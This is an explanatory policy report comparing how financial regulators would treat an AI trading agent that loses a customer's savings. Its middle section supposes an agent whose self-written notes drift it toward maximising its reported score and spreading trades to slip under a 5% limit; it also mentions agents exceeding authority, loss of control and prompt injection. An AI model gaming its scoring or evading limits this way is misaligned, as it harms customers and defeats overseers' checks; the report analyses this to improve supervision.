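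National authorities now have to decide what to do with the FSB's AI guidance, and their record with FSB recommendations is mixed. Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026) reports on an independent review of the FSB, led by its former chair Randal Quarles and published the day before the guidance. The review followed a 2025 report that found delays and stalled progress in carrying out recommendations. It attributes this mainly to national differences in law, markets and political capacity, but also finds that the FSB sometimes made its recommendations harder to apply. It advises the FSB to start with high-level principles for emerging risks and add detail as understanding improves. The AI guidance fits that advice, but uniform rules on agents are probably a long way off.

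### How the main regimes would treat the trade

| Regime | Legal force | What it offers after the teacher's trade | Main weakness for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers regime | Binding | A named executive who must have taken reasonable steps | "Reasonable steps" is hard to apply to an agent nobody fully understands |
| Singapore's financial guidelines and agent framework | Guidance | A list of what the bank should have done before launch | No fine simply for ignoring the guidance |
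| US model-risk guidance | Guidance | Nothing specific, because it leaves out agents | Examiners have to rely on general duties |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Very little, because trading is not on its high-risk list | Covers uses that legislators listed in advance |
| DORA | Binding | Rights over the vendor, and reports of major incidents | Designed for failures of technology and security rather than bad decisions |
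| IOSCO's toolkit | Help for supervisors | Common ground for securities regulators | No power over firms |

**Singapore** has gone furthest in writing guidance specifically for AI agents. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a voluntary framework that asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before launch, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, had proposed separate AI guidelines for financial firms in November 2025, which also covered agents. Firms would have to list their uses of AI and grade each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Breaking such guidelines is not an offence in itself, but how well a firm follows them can affect the regulator's overall assessment of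 its risk.

**The United States** has a more obvious gap, which Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stronger financial regulation, pointed out in its response to the Financial Stability Board. When US banking regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026, they excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers how banks test and control the models they use, so it would have been the most natural place for a bank to find out, for example, how often to retest an agent. The exclusion doesn't make the teacher's trade acceptable, because regulators can still act against a bank for unsafe practices. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, had also already listed agents that act beyond their intended authority among the risks in its 2026 oversight report.

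The exclusion might be sensible caution, since detailed rules written for one generation of models can be useless for the next. It is also consistent with the current mood in Washington. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk AI. Bowman also chairs the FSB committee that GFMA addressed its comments to. A lighter touch makes sense for an agent that drafts meeting notes, but that doesn't show how to treat an agent that trades for customers.

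**The European Union** has the most law, but less of it applies to the trade than one might expect. The AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, including human oversight and record-keeping. In finance, its list of these systems covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or prices their life and health insurance. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a summer amendment postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The delay matters for an agent that decides on loans, but it makes almost no difference to the teacher because an agent that manages investments isn't on the list.

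Ordinary investment law protects her better. A firm that manages a customer's portfolio must keep the investments suitable for that customer, whoever or whatever chooses them. The European Securities and Markets Authority told firms in 2024 that their management remains responsible for decisions made with AI tools.

DORA helps with the vendor because it sets minimum terms for contracts on important technology services. It may not lead to an incident report. Firms must report major technology incidents, with a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of them, but a $24,000 loss for one customer is far too small to count as major. If the same fault hit 400 customers, the loss would be $9.6 million, but the bank might still argue that its technology worked as normal and the agent merely chose a bad investment. A supervisor should state in advance that an action outside an agent's authority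 counts as an incident even if every system stayed online.

IOSCO, the securities regulators' body, published its AI Supervisory Toolkit in May 2026. According to GFMA, IOSCO will now look at firms' emerging practices in governance, disclosure, record-keeping and reporting. If regulators ask the same questions, they could compare firms in different countries more easily, but each national regulator still needs its own power to act on the answers.

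### Existing rules or new ones

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in September 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. These require good outcomes for retail customers and make senior managers responsible, whatever technology a firm uses. Internationally, GFMA similarly wants firms to manage AI through their existing systems for model, technology and supplier risk, adding to them only where AI brings a new problem.

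Such rules have advantages. The 5% limit protects the teacher from an agent, a fixed program and a careless employee alike. A rule that applied only to "agents" would start arguments over whether a given program is one, and GFMA reports that its members already face different definitions within the same region. New rules can also duplicate old ones, so staff document the same control twice.

Critics mostly accept that the old rules apply, but doubt that firms and supervisors know what those rules require. In *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2026), the Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs, asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how its consumer rules apply to AI and how much senior managers need to understand about it. The committee also wanted stress tests built around AI, and called on the government to use its powers over critical suppliers. Breeden is mainly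 concerned about the market as a whole, which is why she asks about market-wide guardrails.

Better Markets fears that a list of voluntary practices will validate whatever each firm already does. It goes further by asking for a named senior person to answer for every high-risk use. That person could not pass the responsibility to a vendor, or be excused because the firm can't explain what the AI did. Before giving full autonomy to an agent that handles customers' money, a bank would have to justify it.

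British rules already contain much of the first demand, which is one reason the dispute differs between the UK and the US. The UK dispute is largely about explaining an existing duty. Better Markets is asking for something new in the US, where no general rule requires a bank to assign each part of its business to a named executive.

GFMA's own comments contain the best evidence against relying on existing rules alone. Those rules hold a bank responsible for its suppliers, on the assumption that the bank can find out what it needs to know. GFMA says banks often can't, and the rules on financial firms often don't reach suppliers in other countries. It concludes that supervisors should expect less of banks. One could equally conclude that somebody should require more of suppliers. If nobody does, the teacher still gets her money back from the bank, but the fault stays in the model and the next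 bank discovers it the same way.

### An agent whose objective changes after approval

A specific case makes the two positions easier to judge. Suppose the bank approves the agent in March to earn a steady return for the teacher, and neither the developer nor the vendor changes anything afterwards. The agent keeps notes from one quarter to the next, and the bank scores it every quarter. By September the notes are full of trades that improved the score, and the agent is in effect pursuing the highest return it can report.

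In one version, the agent buys the $100,000 of drug company shares. In another, it sells her bonds and puts $19,000 into each of 20 small, volatile companies. Every holding is below the 5% limit, yet 95% of her savings are in risky shares. If the shares fall 30%, she loses $114,000, compared with $30,000 in the first version, where the agent broke the limit.

| Rule | One purchase of $100,000 | Twenty purchases of $19,000 |
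|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep investments suitable | The bank is liable | The bank is liable, once somebody notices |
| Review after a new model, tool or prompt | Doesn't happen, because nobody changed any of these | Doesn't happen, for the same reason |
| Yearly review in March | Finds the problem six months later | The same, if reviewers look at total risk |
| Review after any action outside the documented scope | Starts after the purchase | Starts only if the scope includes a limit on total risk |
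| Monthly test on fixed scenarios | May show the change before the purchase | May show the change before the purchases |

The suitability duty covers both versions, including the worse one that a precise numerical limit misses, and its drafters did not have to anticipate AI agents for it to do so. This supports the FCA and GFMA on who is liable.

It does much less to help anyone notice the problem in time. The FSB's warning that agents can change over time focuses on new tools and prompts, and here the agent received neither. Better Markets proposes an automatic reassessment whenever an AI system acts outside its documented scope. This would be a real improvement in the first version because it would stop a second purchase. It would do nothing in the second version unless the bank had described the scope in terms of risk as well as company limits.

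Even a binding AI law might not cover this. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when somebody substantially modifies a high-risk system. If the teacher's agent were on the high-risk list, lawyers could dispute whether the notes it wrote to itself count as such a modification.

The monthly test is the only rule in the table that could catch the change before any money moves. A supervisor probably doesn't need a new law to ask for it, because general duties to manage risk are broad enough. But those duties don't mention such a test, so a bank that skips it can fairly claim that nobody told it to do one. On this gap, GFMA is right that supervisors already have the powers they need, and Better Markets is right that they should spell out what they expect. A page of supervisory guidance that requires firms to retest agents' goals and keep the results would meet most of both sides' concerns.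 Testing 300 agents by hand for an hour each month would take 300 hours of staff time, so firms would have to automate the test for all but the riskiest agents.

That page of guidance would not help when only the developer has the relevant information, or when 20 banks' agents change in the same direction. The critics' case for new powers is stronger for these two problems.

### What regulators outside finance add

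The European Commission has direct power over developers, which financial supervisors lack. The AI Act sets duties for makers of general-purpose models, and stricter duties for makers of the most capable ones. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models, imposing fines and, in serious cases, having a model withdrawn from the EU market.

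A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Signatories must assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code's definition of loss of control includes people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the legal duties still apply to it.

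A financial supervisor could reasonably rely on the code to establish that a developer has examined the risk, and could ask a bank whether its supplier has signed it. But the supervisor can't infer that the model is safe for trading, because the code is about large-scale harm. A model could pass every test for such harm and still stop applying a 5% limit. The assessments go to the Commission's AI Office, so a financial supervisor may never see them unless the two authorities agree to share them.

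Incident reports have the same problem. Under the code, developers report serious cyber breaches involving their models within five days and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, also requires reports, but it counts loss of control of a model as an incident only when it causes death or injury. Neither would have produced a report about the teacher. Financial supervisors therefore need their own reports from banks, ideally using shared categories. GFMA asks for agreed terms for AI failures such as model drift and prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions), matched to the cyber reports that firms already make. Without agreed terms, a bank might report the same event as a cyber incident in one country and a trading error in another.

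Independent audits, which Illinois has written into law, could give banks better evidence than a developer's description of its own work. A supervisor should ask which model version the auditor examined, who paid for the audit, and whether it covered the model's behaviour or only paperwork. An audit from January is weak evidence about a version released in June. An audit of the developer also can't cover the vendor's software or the bank's own limits, where most of the teacher's protection failed.

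Government testing institutes are probably the most useful partners on technical questions. The UK's AI Security Institute can find dangerous behaviour that no bank has the staff or access to look for, as it did when it tested GPT-6 Astra. A supervisor could use such a finding to decide which banks to question first. But the institute needs developers' cooperation to get early access to models, and it has no power to block a release. It also doesn't test a bank's particular combination of model, tools and instructions, so it couldn't have certified the teacher's agent.

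Financial supervisors most need these bodies to tell them quickly when a model has a fault and which version is affected. The bank's inventory can then show which agents use that version. To get that warning, supervisors need agreements that let the AI Office and the testing institutes share confidential findings with them, and a contact who will answer on the day a finding arrives.
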